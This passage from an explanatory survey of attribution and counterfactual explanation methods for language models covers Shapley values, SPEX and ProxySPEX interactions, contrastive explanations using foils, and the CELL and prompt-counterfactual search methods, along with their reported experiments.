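| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

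Efficiency fails in the first row because terms that should cancel no longer do. With two units, A and B, the value of the prompt that contains only A enters the total twice, each time with a weight of one half. It counts positively in A's score, as the result of adding A, and negatively in B's, as the starting point for adding B. If the first response gives 0.7 and the second 0.5, the total is off by 0.1.

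Caching one response per subset solves this problem and reduces the number of queries from about $n2^n$ to $2^n$ for $n$ units. But the axioms then hold for the saved responses, which may be unrepresentative. Suppose sentence C has no effect on the probability of any response, but the saved responses with and without C happen to differ in wording. C then gets a non-zero score without violating the null-player axiom, because it did make a difference in the saved responses. The "Yes" entries in the first row also depend on the saved responses, and Naudot and colleagues describe them as conditional on what one observes. They also warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is.

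Averaging several responses for each subset reduces the noise, but it doesn't restore efficiency if each use of a subset gets a new average. Saving each subset's average and reusing it would do both, but would take several times as many model calls.

The sliding window considers a few adjacent units at a time and keeps everything outside the window. For 30 units and a window of three, it needs at most 224 queries. In the notice, with the sentences in the order A, B, C and a window of two, the first window contains A and B and gives each 1/2. The second contains B and C, and because A is always present, B makes no difference and scores 0. Although A and B are interchangeable, their positions give them different final scores. A appears only in the first window and keeps its 1/2, while B averages 1/4 over both windows.

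Naudot and colleagues compared these methods by asking GPT-4.1 mini to suggest a diagnosis from four to ten symptoms. The cached scores stayed closest to the uncached Shapley values as the number of symptoms varied. Leave-one-out fluctuated considerably, and a window of three fell between the two. The uncached values were themselves computed from sampled responses, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

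### Units that matter together

Even exact Shapley values can hide how units combine. In this table, the output is 0 with neither sentence A nor sentence B and 1 with both. The interaction is the output with both sentences minus the sum of the outputs with A alone and B alone.

| How A and B combine | Output with A or B alone | Leave-one-out, A and B | Shapley value, A and B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
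| Either is enough | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| Their effects add up | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | +1 |

A negative interaction means that the sentences are redundant, and a positive one means that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley values are the same in all three cases, so you can't use them to distinguish a fact that appears twice from a conclusion that needs two facts.

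*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is favourable on its own. SPEX scores the pair instead.

The difficulty is finding the important combinations. A prompt with 100 units contains about 75 million sets of five. SPEX describes the output for every subset $S$ of units that remain in the prompt as a sum over all possible sets $T$:

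$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T).$$

The sign is positive if $S$ contains an even number of the units in $T$ and negative if it contains an odd number. The coefficient $F(T)$ measures how strongly the output depends on that pattern. SPEX assumes that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones involve few units, usually fewer than five. It chooses which units to mask in each query using an error-correcting code, a tool for correcting errors in digital messages, so that every large coefficient leaves a distinctive pattern of signs in the results. A decoding algorithm identifies the set $T$ from that pattern.

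This works for inputs of around 1,000 units, whereas methods that list every combination become impractical beyond about 20. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that it still needs about 20,000 queries for 100 units. For generated text, the experiments rescored the original response, which requires log probabilities.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They masked random parts of each input and used R² to measure how well the surrogate predicted the output. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. For long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score units separately. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, its highest-ranked set of three matched the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

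They also examined a mistake by GPT-4o mini on a changed version of the trolley problem. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. Confirming this would require a further test, such as replacing the trolley with a less famous vehicle.

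ProxySPEX needs fewer queries because it also assumes that if a large set of units matters, smaller sets within it usually matter too. In a check on a sentiment classifier and an image-caption matching model, this held for more than 80% of the smaller sets obtained by dropping one unit. ProxySPEX masks random units, queries the model and trains decision trees, which are good at learning nested combinations, to predict the results. An algorithm then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees.

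ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to produce equally faithful explanations. Across four datasets, two of them involving text generated by Llama models, it predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, the kind of surrogate that ContextCite uses. Removing the units it ranked highest also changed the output more. But its experiments used 1,300 to 5,300 queries for an input of 100 units, while ContextCite used 32 for 98 sentences. Many users will accept a less accurate list of separate scores to avoid the extra queries.

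Both assumptions can fail. In an idealised version of "never fails", deleting either word alone makes the sentence negative, while deleting both leaves it positive. Only the pair has a large coefficient, so the pattern is not nested. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their trees do worse on such patterns. The Shapley values of "never" and "fails" would both be zero, even though deleting either word alone reverses the result.

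Butler and colleagues also cite SHAP's negative R², which means that its predictions were worse than always predicting the average output. Correctly calculated Shapley values can also produce a negative R². If three sentences each state the date, each gets a score of 1/3. These scores predict an output of 1/3 for a prompt that contains only one of the sentences, when the true output is 1. Over all eight subsets of the sentences, R² is about −0.9. A negative R² shows that Shapley values predict outputs poorly, which is a different task from dividing credit fairly.

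### Credit for uninformative words

A fair division can also give most of the credit to irrelevant words. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024, since revised to include newer models) studies experiments in which language models choose between products, such as two flights. The choice should depend on facts such as the price, but in one prompt the four values that described the flights received only 11.2% of the total credit, counting scores by their absolute size. The rest went to other words, punctuation and line breaks. The facts received less than half of the credit in every such analysis, across four models, three prompt templates and 16 tasks for each.

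The models chose decisively when one flight was clearly better, so these figures do not mean that they ignored the prices. The baseline probably explains the figures, because the scores divide up the difference between the results for a completely masked prompt and the full one. Suppose a model can choose only if it sees the price and nine words of instructions, and has no preference if any of the ten is missing. Each of the ten then gets 10% of the credit, although only the price favours one flight over the other. Ignoring the scores' signs adds to the effect, because many small positive and negative scores accumulate instead of cancelling.

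Someone who wants to know whether price affects the model's choice should compare two complete prompts with different prices, which keeps the instructions in place and gives them no credit. Harmless wording can still have an effect. In a separate analysis of ten edits to a flight prompt, changing "the following" to "these" had no effect on its own. Together with the other nine edits, it reduced the log odds of choosing flight A by 0.25, which would lower an even chance to about 44%. The edit's Shapley value was only −0.09 because it averages the edit's effect over all combinations of edits.

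### From a fair share to a cause

Users of attribution scores usually want to know what caused a response. Shapley values have a causal basis because each difference they average is measured experimentally, by adding a unit to a prompt and observing the model's output. However, a unit's effect in the user's particular prompt can be quite different from the average.

The first table in the discussion of interactions illustrates a general limit. Let $x$ be the output when either A or B is present alone. Each sentence's Shapley value is

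$$\tfrac12\,x+\tfrac12\,(1-x)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $x$ is. Removing one sentence from the full prompt lowers the output by $1-x$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. So the scores alone cannot tell a user what would happen if one of the sentences were missing. With more units, the problem grows: for 30 sentences, the calculation condenses about a billion outputs into 30 scores, and many different models would produce the same 30. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' loan example had the same ambiguity, since the scores stayed at 0.5 whether the applicant had to change one thing or both.

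This argument assumes that nothing else is known about how the units combine. If their effects simply add up, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score are identical, and both correctly predict the effect of a removal. Effects in generated text are sometimes nearly additive, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example about Antarctica. But ProxySPEX's advantage over LASSO on question answering suggests that interactions are often large enough to matter. A user can't tell from the scores whether this is true of their prompt.

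The shares also depend on how one divides the prompt into units. Suppose sentence B consists of two phrases, "The bridge closes" and "on Monday", and the chatbot needs both to get the date from B. Treating each phrase as a separate unit raises A's Shapley value from 1/2 to 2/3 and gives the two phrases 1/6 each. Splitting B changes neither the prompt nor the model, so it should not change A's score if that score measures how much A caused the answer.

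Defenders of the Shapley value can accept all of this. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that attribution methods are approximations, but they consider Shapley values a reasonable choice because the principles are well established and intuitive, and there is some evidence that they are useful. Horovicz and Goldshmidt list TokenSHAP's assumption that contributions add up as a limitation. Dividing credit is also a legitimate aim in itself. For example, a publisher splitting a payment among the sources of an answer has good reason to pay identical sources equally and to make the shares add up to the full payment, which leave-one-out does not guarantee.

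For a causal question, the scores are more useful as a guide to further tests. Once they have singled out sentences A and B in a long notice, we can prompt the chatbot three more times, without A, without B and without either. The answers show whether it needed both sentences or could have answered from just one.

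## Why one output rather than another

Much of a prompt, such as its instructions and punctuation, helps make any sensible answer likely. These parts got most of the Shapley credit when a model chose between two flights. A user who asks why the model chose one flight is usually comparing it with the other, and needs to know which parts of the prompt favoured the chosen one.

### Fact and foil

Philosophers call the event to be explained the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) illustrate how the foil matters with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied "because that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

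The philosopher Peter Lipton gave the idea its best-known form. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), he starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. Most events have too many causes to list, and only some of them explain anything. In *Making a Difference*, he gives the example of a fire caused by both oxygen and a spark, where normally only the spark explains it. A foil helps to pick out the relevant cause. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) summarises Lipton's "difference condition", under which an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must identify a causal difference. This means citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Oxygen, for example, can't explain why a fire broke out today rather than yesterday, because it was there on both days.

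Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this idea to language models. They call the actual output the target and separate two kinds of explanation:

- A contrastive explanation gives the reason why the model produced the target instead of the foil.
- A counterfactual explanation describes how to change the input so that the model becomes more likely to produce the foil.

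Suppose a chatbot recommends the train. A contrastive explanation would be "It recommended the train rather than the plane because you said you hate flying." A counterfactual explanation would be "If you had said you were in a hurry, it would have recommended the plane," which describes a change involving words that were not in the prompt. However, some later work, including a search method called CELL, uses "contrastive explanation" to mean the changed prompt itself.

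### Scoring words against a foil

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. Here $q(y\mid x)$ is the model's output for the next token $y$ given the prompt $x$, such as its log probability. The target is $y_t$ and the foil is $y_f$.

- Contrastive gradient norm calculates how quickly $q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x)$ responds to small changes in the vector that represents a prompt token inside the model. It adds up the absolute sizes of these responses, so the score has no sign and can't show which output the token favours.
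- Contrastive gradient × input multiplies the same gradient by the token's vector. A positive score means that the token favours the target, and a negative one that it favours the foil.
- Contrastive erasure blanks out token $x_i$ and measures how much more the target loses than the foil:

$$S^*_E(x_i)=\bigl[q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_t\mid x_{\neg i})\bigr]-\bigl[q(y_f\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x_{\neg i})\bigr].$$

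The first two methods need gradients, which only someone with access to the model's internals can compute. Erasure needs only the probabilities of the target and the foil. Yin and Neubig erased a token by setting its vector to zero, which also requires internal access, but an outsider can delete or mask the token instead.

An example from Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, shows why the choice of foil matters. A model continues "Amanda was respected by some" with "waitresses". The probabilities in this table are invented.

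| Word blanked out | "waitresses" | "waitress" | "pictures" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| "some" | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| "respected" | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

Ordinary leave-one-out, using log probabilities, scores "some" at 1.39 and "respected" at 1.61. Both words seem to matter about equally, but the scores don't show what each one does. With "waitress" as the foil, "some" scores 2.30 and "respected" scores 0, because only "some" favours the plural. With "pictures" as the foil, "some" scores 0 and "respected" scores 4.61, because pictures can't respect anyone.

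Contrastive erasure is leave-one-out with a different scalarizer, the log probability of the target output minus that of the foil. LIME and SHAP can use the same scalarizer. If a word's Shapley values for both outputs already exist, its value for the difference is its value for the target minus its value for the foil.

### Tests on grammar and on people

Yin and Neubig tested their methods on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two older models with 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, the foil is "himself" and the decisive word is "Katherine". They scored each method 1 if it ranked the decisive word first, 1/2 if it ranked it second, and so on, then averaged the scores over the sentences. The table shows some of the results for erasure.

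| Target and foil | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help *herself / himself* | 0.764 | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.903 |
| Raymond is selling this *sketch / sketches* | 0.604 | 0.363 | 0.543 | 0.811 |
| Tracy praises those lucky *guys / guy* | 0.583 | 0.680 | 0.333 | 0.697 |
| Even these trucks have *often / ever* slowed | 0.556 | 0.684 | 0.960 | 0.556 |

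Across 11 sets of sentences and both models, contrastive erasure did better in 18 of 22 comparisons. One exception is GPT-2's result for "this sketch", where the decisive word comes directly before the target. Ordinary explanations often give their highest score to the preceding token, so they can get such sentences right whatever the model relied on. The foil generally helped more when the decisive word was further from the target. The test also assumes that the model uses the grammatically decisive word.

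In a user study, ten machine learning graduate students saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. They made 4,000 guesses. GPT-2 preferred the true next word in half of the examples, so always choosing that word would have been right 50% of the time.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
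|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil improved accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.050). For erasure, it raised the share of explanations that participants rated useful by 18 percentage points. Contrastive explanations may therefore seem much more helpful than they are.

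Yin and Neubig also compared the explanations for thousands of different foils. Foils of the same grammatical kind tended to have similar explanations. When the target was a male pronoun, for instance, female pronouns often formed a group. This suggests that a user doesn't always need the exact foil, as long as they choose one of the right kind.

### Following the probabilities through the prompt

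Feng and colleagues, who supplied the "waitresses" example, took a different approach called Token Distribution Dynamics. A language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position in the prompt, not just at the end. The method tracks how the gap between target and foil changes as the prompt gets longer. If $r_i$ is the target's probability minus the foil's after the first $i$ tokens, the forward version scores token $i$ at

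$$c_i=r_i-r_{i-1}.$$

The backward version starts with only the last token of the prompt and adds the earlier ones one at a time, so each token's score is the change in the gap when it is added to the tokens after it. A bidirectional version sums each token's forward and backward scores. A Shapley calculation would average over all possible orders of adding tokens, whereas the forward and backward versions use one order each and the bidirectional version combines those two.

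The forward version compares two possible next words even at points where neither is likely. "Like" or "hate" could follow "This design is quite novel and fantastic. I really", but neither is likely to follow "This design is quite", so the gap between them at that point shows little about what "novel" contributes later. The backward version avoids this problem because every text it tests ends with the same words as the full prompt.

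With an open model, the forward version needs one pass, whereas the backward version needs one pass per token. Neither needs gradients. In principle, an outsider could get the same numbers by submitting shortened prompts to an interface that continues raw text and reports probabilities for any token. Chat interfaces are less suitable because the model replies to a shortened prompt as if it were a complete message, instead of continuing it.

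In their tests, Feng and colleagues blanked out the whole prompt and restored its tokens in ranked order, 20% at a time. After each step, they measured the target's share of the combined probability of target and foil. A higher average share is better.

| Method | GPT-2 large | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive gradient × input | 64.7% | 59.7% |
| Forward | 67.3% | 62.8% |
| Backward | 70.5% | 63.7% |
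| Bidirectional | 70.0% | 65.5% |
| Backward, no foil | 67.5% | 63.8% |

The last row shows that the foil contributed only part of the improvement. Without a foil, the backward version still beat contrastive gradient × input, and on LLaMA2 it did as well as with one. The comparison omitted contrastive erasure, the closest black-box alternative, so it doesn't show whether the method is better than removing one token at a time.

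The target and the foil can also be groups of tokens. In another experiment, the target was a list of toxic words and the foil was every other token. Feng and colleagues blanked out the highest-scoring 15% of tokens in 1,225 prompts known to produce toxic text. The average toxicity of GPT-2's continuations fell from 0.49 to 0.20, compared with 0.24 when they selected the tokens by contrastive gradient norm. Toxicity would be expected to fall if the method had found words that affected the output.

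### Comparing two complete answers

All the experiments so far contrast individual tokens, but the same subtraction works for complete responses. Given a target response $y^t$ and a foil $y^f$, the scalarizer is

$$D(x)=\log p(y^t\mid x)-\log p(y^f\mid x).$$

Rescoring supplies both terms. The foil can be any text, including one the model never wrote.

Suppose a user asks how to get to Lyon and adds "I hate flying", "I have to arrive by noon" and "Reply in three words". The chatbot replies "Take the train", and the user wonders why it didn't reply "Take the plane". The log probabilities in this table are invented.

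| Prompt | "Take the train" | "Take the plane" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.4 | −3.0 | 2.6 |
| Without "I hate flying" | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Without "I have to arrive by noon" | −0.3 | −4.1 | 3.8 |
| Without "Reply in three words" | −6.4 | −9.0 | 2.6 |

An explanation of the target alone would give the instruction about length a score of 6.0, the dislike of flying 0.8 and the deadline −0.1. The contrastive scores are 0, 3.2 and −1.2. The length instruction scores 0 because it makes both replies more likely by the same amount. The deadline hardly affects the target's probability, but it favours the plane. Without "I hate flying", the plane becomes the more likely reply.

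This example works well partly because the replies differ in only one word. The opening "Take the" has the same probability in both, so it cancels and the difference comes entirely from the last word. Longer replies that differ in style or length are harder to compare. If removing a unit lowers the log probability of every token by 0.1, a 10-token target loses 1 and a 50-token foil loses 5, so the unit seems to favour the foil by 4 merely because the foil is longer. Averaging over the tokens would remove this effect, but it would also dilute the few words the user cares about. Creating the foil by editing the actual response only where the two need to differ avoids much of the problem.

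A single sentence is also a narrow foil, because the user probably means any reply that recommends flying, whether it says "Take the plane" or "Book a flight". Feng and colleagues handled several target or foil tokens by adding up their probabilities. One could do the same with a list of replies, although no list would cover every wording.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) also contrasts complete responses, but for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses instead of writing them. Its explanations list differences in behaviour between the target and the foil rather than influential parts of the prompt. Its grading scheme deducts marks if a listed property also applies to the foil, much as Lipton's difference condition would rule out oxygen as an explanation of the fire.

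### Who chooses the foil

When people ask why something happened, they rarely state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how listeners infer it. About 50 people read short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window, and chose which alternative someone asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. Other groups judged which event they had expected, which was most similar to the actual one, or which could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for prior expectation.

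Language models were less reliable at this task. Llama-3.1-70B picked the most popular human answer in 12 of 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. Each scene had three options, so random guessing would average 5. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that chatbot users may need to state the foil. For an explanation tool, this means asking the user for the foil instead of guessing it.

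If the user only knows that the answer is wrong, someone still has to find a suitable alternative. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that small open models made on standard benchmarks. They located the first wrong token and looked for a replacement, or foil, that would lead the model to a correct answer. In one case, a model that had been told not to use commas wrote one after "In the land of thy golden halls", and the foil was "and". They found suitable pairs for only 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark. On three of the four benchmarks, they failed most often because they found no replacement that led to a correct answer.

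Tan and colleagues' attribution method needs the model's internals, but a black-box method would have the same difficulty finding a foil, the alternative output to compare against. Many errors build up over several steps, and no single token separates the wrong answer from a right one. Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting phrases or reasoning steps as future work. When several foils are reasonable, the choice between them may matter less. In a check on 12 mistakes, they tried three other contrast pairs for each, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that pushed the model most towards the error stayed the same.

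### Does the foil have to be plausible?

A foil is useful only if it makes sense in the context. If the foil for "Take the train" were a remark about bananas, every part of the prompt that makes travel advice likely would score highly again, including the question itself. In the extreme case, removing parts of the prompt has no effect on the foil's probability, and the contrastive scores are identical to the ordinary ones.

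A foil can also make sense to the user but be very unlikely for the model. Someone may reasonably ask why a chatbot gave a false date rather than the true one, even if it would almost never give the true one. The scores can still be calculated, but they can be misleading. If removing a sentence raises the foil's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, that change alone gives the sentence a score of 6.9, more than twice that of "I hate flying", even though the user would never see a difference in the replies. Reporting the foil's probability along with the scores is therefore useful. If that probability stays close to zero whatever one removes, the model may not have given that answer because of its training rather than the prompt.

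### What is possible with text alone

When probabilities are unavailable, the most direct substitute is to sample many replies to each version of the prompt and count how many recommend the train, the plane or neither. Suppose that 40 replies to the full prompt include 32 for the train and 4 for the plane, and that removing "I hate flying" changes these counts to 14 and 22. The log of the train-to-plane ratio falls from 2.08 to −0.45, so the sentence scores 2.53. This approach covers every wording of the foil, but it takes 40 queries for each version of the prompt. It also fails if the foil never appears in the sample, which happens about two-thirds of the time when the foil has a probability of 1%.

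An option that needs less computation is to generate one reply per version and subtract the reply's similarity to the foil from its similarity to the target, using embeddings or another text-only measure. This works even for foils the model never writes, but the score changes only when the reply does. One could also ask the model to choose between "train" and "plane". That turns the problem back into classification, but it explains a choice between two listed options, and the plane might not have come up if the user hadn't mentioned it.

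Another approach is to ask the model for its reasons and then test them. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models picked one of several candidates and explained why they had rejected a rival, naming a fact missing from the rival's profile. The experimenters inserted that fact and asked again. This changed the models' choices more than inserting an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and the result held whichever model they excluded from the analysis. The test needs only text, and the foil is known from the start because it is one of the listed candidates.

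## Finding a changed prompt that changes the response

A contrastive explanation shows which parts of the prompt favoured the train over the plane, but not how the user would have had to change the prompt to get the plane. Counterfactual search looks for such a change. A generator has no label to flip, so someone has to decide which changes to the response count. One approach compares the new response with the original and looks for a contradiction or a loss of quality. Another ignores the original response and checks whether responses to the changed prompt still have a certain property, such as a negative tone.

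### Replacing the label with a score

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, compare the new response with the original. Let $x_0$ be the original prompt and $y_0$ the response to it, and let $x_c$ be a changed prompt and $y_c$ the response to that. Their method, CELL, looks for

$$\min_{x_c}\; d(x_0,x_c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x_0,y_0,y_c)\ge\delta .$$

Here $d$ measures the size of the edit, $g$ scores how the new response compares with the old one, and $\delta$ is a threshold. Wachter and colleagues' formula also had a distance term, but its other term needed a target value for the classifier's output. In CELL, $g$ can be any score that means something to the user, and text-only access is enough to compute it. Luss and colleagues use two scores:

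- Preference: a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer compares $y_0$ and $y_c$ as answers to the original prompt. The score is high if $y_0$ is the better answer.
- Contradiction: a natural language inference model estimates how likely it is that $y_c$ contradicts $y_0$.

In what Luss and colleagues call a contrastive explanation, the chatbot gave its response because a slightly different prompt would have led to a worse or contradictory one.

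Both scores can accept an edit that only changes what the question is about. Suppose a user asks when the next train to Lyon leaves and the chatbot replies "It leaves at 8". If the search changes "Lyon" to "Nice", the chatbot might reply "It leaves at 9". An inference model that sees only the two replies will label them a contradiction, although both can be true. The edit also passes the preference score, because "It leaves at 9" is a bad answer to the question about Lyon. The search has found that the destination matters, but the user probably knew that already. An edit that changed the answer while keeping the question's meaning would be more useful, but neither score favours such edits.

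### Greedy and budgeted search

CELL comes in two versions. Both divide the prompt into pieces of one or more words, hide a piece and let an infilling model write something else in the gap, with the side effects that infilling has. The greedy version, m-CELL, works as follows:

1. It changes each piece in turn, sends each changed prompt to the chatbot and scores the responses.
2. If the best score passes the threshold, it returns that prompt.
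3. Otherwise it keeps the best change and repeats the first step with the remaining pieces.

For a prompt of 24 one-word pieces, the first round takes 24 queries, the second 23, and so on. Changing five words takes 110 queries, or 990 in a 200-word prompt.

The budgeted version, which is simply called CELL, limits this cost:

1. The user sets a maximum number of queries, and the search spreads them over several rounds.
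2. In each round, it changes only a sample of the pieces and scores the responses.
3. It keeps the most promising prompts and spends later queries on changing them further.
4. It stops when a response passes the threshold or the queries run out.

The budgeted search must split its budget between trying new places to edit and building on edits that already look promising. Like m-CELL, it can miss a pair of words that matter only together, because changing either word alone looks unpromising.

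### Did CELL find real contradictions?

Luss and colleagues tested CELL on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With the contradiction score, the budgeted search succeeded in 58% to 79% of cases and changed 19% to 32% of the words. In a 25-word prompt, that is about five to eight words, and someone who sees eight words change at once can't tell which of them made the difference.

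A separate test, on the 8B model only, compared CELL with a baseline that prompts a language model to propose the changed prompt. CELL's changed prompts led to responses that contradicted the original in 75% to 85% of cases, compared with 12% to 15% for the baseline. In the first test, CELL's success rates for the same model were lower, at 58% to 71%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two tests may have counted contradictions differently.

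The size of CELL's lead over the baseline also depends on what is used to detect contradictions. The only inference model the paper names is nli-deberta-v3-base, so the same classifier is apparently used to guide the search and to score the result. This favours any method that tries many prompts. Suppose the classifier wrongly finds a contradiction in 3% of harmless pairs, and its errors are independent. A search that makes 50 queries then has a 78% chance of finding at least one false contradiction, where it will stop and report success, compared with 3% for a baseline that proposes one prompt. The gap is so large that real contradictions probably account for much of it, but measuring how much would require a second classifier or a human reader.

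The constraint also refers to a single new response. If the chatbot samples its responses, it might have contradicted itself without any edit.

### Explaining a property of the response

Goethals and colleagues build randomness into the definition. Their prompt-counterfactual explanations answer the question of what in a prompt leads to responses with a certain characteristic. They start from four challenges and make a choice for each:

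| Challenge | Their choice |
|---|---|
| The output is a whole text, not a label | A separate classifier labels or scores each text |
| A prompt is a sequence, not a set of features | The user picks the units, such as words or sentences |
| Something has to take the place of a removed unit | Underscores mark the gap |
| The same prompt can produce different texts | The system generates many texts, and the explanation refers to a summary of their scores |

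The first choice restores the label by running a classifier on the response. Together, the generator and classifier take a prompt and return a score, as an ordinary classifier does. Because the classifier reads only the generated text, a nasty word in the prompt can't trigger it directly.

Goethals and colleagues introduce their method with the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". They had GPT-2 write 100 stories and measured the sentiment of each. Most were negative but some were positive, so the word "horrible" doesn't determine the sentiment of every story. They therefore took the average over the 100 stories, which was below zero, and looked for words whose removal would raise it above zero. The explanation they found was "horrible", although GPT-2 still wrote a good number of negative stories without it.

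Whether "horrible" counts as the explanation depends on which summary the user picks. The figures in this table are invented but follow the same pattern.

| Summary of 100 stories | With "horrible" | Without it | Required | Is "horrible" an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.4 | 0.2 | Above 0 | Yes |
| Share of negative stories | 70% | 35% | Below 50% | Yes |
| Share of very negative stories | 55% | 20% | Below 5% | No |

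Someone who publishes stories for children would care about the last row. For them, the search would have to try removing more words, and it might find no explanation.

### The search for words to remove

The algorithm, PCE-1, resembles Martens and Provost's search for web pages, but it generates a batch of texts at every step:

1. It generates texts from the full prompt and computes the summary score. If the score doesn't exceed the threshold, there is nothing to explain and the search ends.
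2. It masks each unit alone, generates a new batch and computes the score again.
3. Every unit whose masking brings the score down to the threshold becomes an explanation.
4. It combines the remaining units into pairs, then larger sets. Among sets of equal size, it starts with those whose members lowered the score most on their own.
5. When a set works, it becomes an explanation, and the search skips every larger set that contains it.
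6. The search stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

The algorithm explains high scores, so the dog story would be scored on how negative it is. The prompt has eight words, so with 100 stories per version, the first two steps take 900 stories. If no single word had been enough, testing all 28 pairs of words would have taken another 2,800. Goethals and colleagues therefore used ten texts per version in two of their three case studies. For long prompts, they suggest a coarse-to-fine search, from chapters down to words.

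### Headlines, toxic text and stories

The case studies used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, in the versions that continue a text instead of chatting.

| | Political leaning | Toxicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | News headline | Beginning of a sentence | Long story prompt |
| Unit | Word | Word | Sentence |
| Score | Share of 10 articles classified as right-leaning | Share of 100 texts classified as toxic | Average negative sentiment of 10 stories |
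| Threshold | 5/10 | 5/100 | 0 |
| Explanations per prompt (Llama, OLMo) | 3.06, 4.77 | 5.00, 4.43 | 2.47, 2.40 |
| Units per explanation (Llama, OLMo) | 1.12, 1.04 | 1.08, 1.15 | 2.16, 2.22 |

For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", Llama and OLMo each wrote right-leaning articles in eight of ten runs. Masking "RFK" reduced Llama's count to three. Masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced OLMo's count to zero. These effects make sense, but masking "to" also reduced OLMo's count, from eight to one.

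Such function words appear throughout the results. Given the fragment "That it's led by a 'band of merry Trump-", Llama produced toxic text in 27 of 100 runs. Masking either "of" or "a" brought the count to zero, and a drop of that size over 100 runs isn't chance. In the Boeing headline, masking "from" or "is" took OLMo from seven right-leaning articles to none. The underscores themselves are a more likely cause than the words they hide, because a model that continues text may continue a sentence with a blank as if it were an exercise or a form, and so write something that is neither toxic nor partisan. "Of" may also matter as part of the familiar phrase "band of merry men", but that doesn't explain the Boeing result. Goethals and colleagues report that special mask tokens gave comparable results, but those also leave a visible gap. A simple control would be to insert a blank between two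 words without hiding anything. If the toxic texts still disappear, the hidden word wasn't the reason.

Another of their tests avoids this problem because it masks nothing. They ranked words by how often each appeared in an explanation, relative to how often it appeared in the headlines. "IMF", "Netanyahu" and "Trump" stood out for both models. They then searched 21,382 headlines that they hadn't analysed and picked the 100 with the most words from the top 20. OLMo's articles for these were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines (p = 0.008). The explanations therefore contain information about new prompts. That information may concern topics more than words, since headlines that mention Netanyahu also differ from the average headline in subject.

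The equivalent test for toxicity is less convincing. GPT-4o mini wrote new prompts around five words chosen at random from either the explanations or the prompts that had most often led to toxic text. Prompts using words from the explanations produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for those using words from the earlier prompts. Both rates are well above the 0.6% for ordinary prompts in the dataset, but the difference between them is small and the paper reports no significance test for it. A tester looking for prompts that provoke toxic output would do nearly as well by taking words from prompts already known to provoke it, without generating explanations first.

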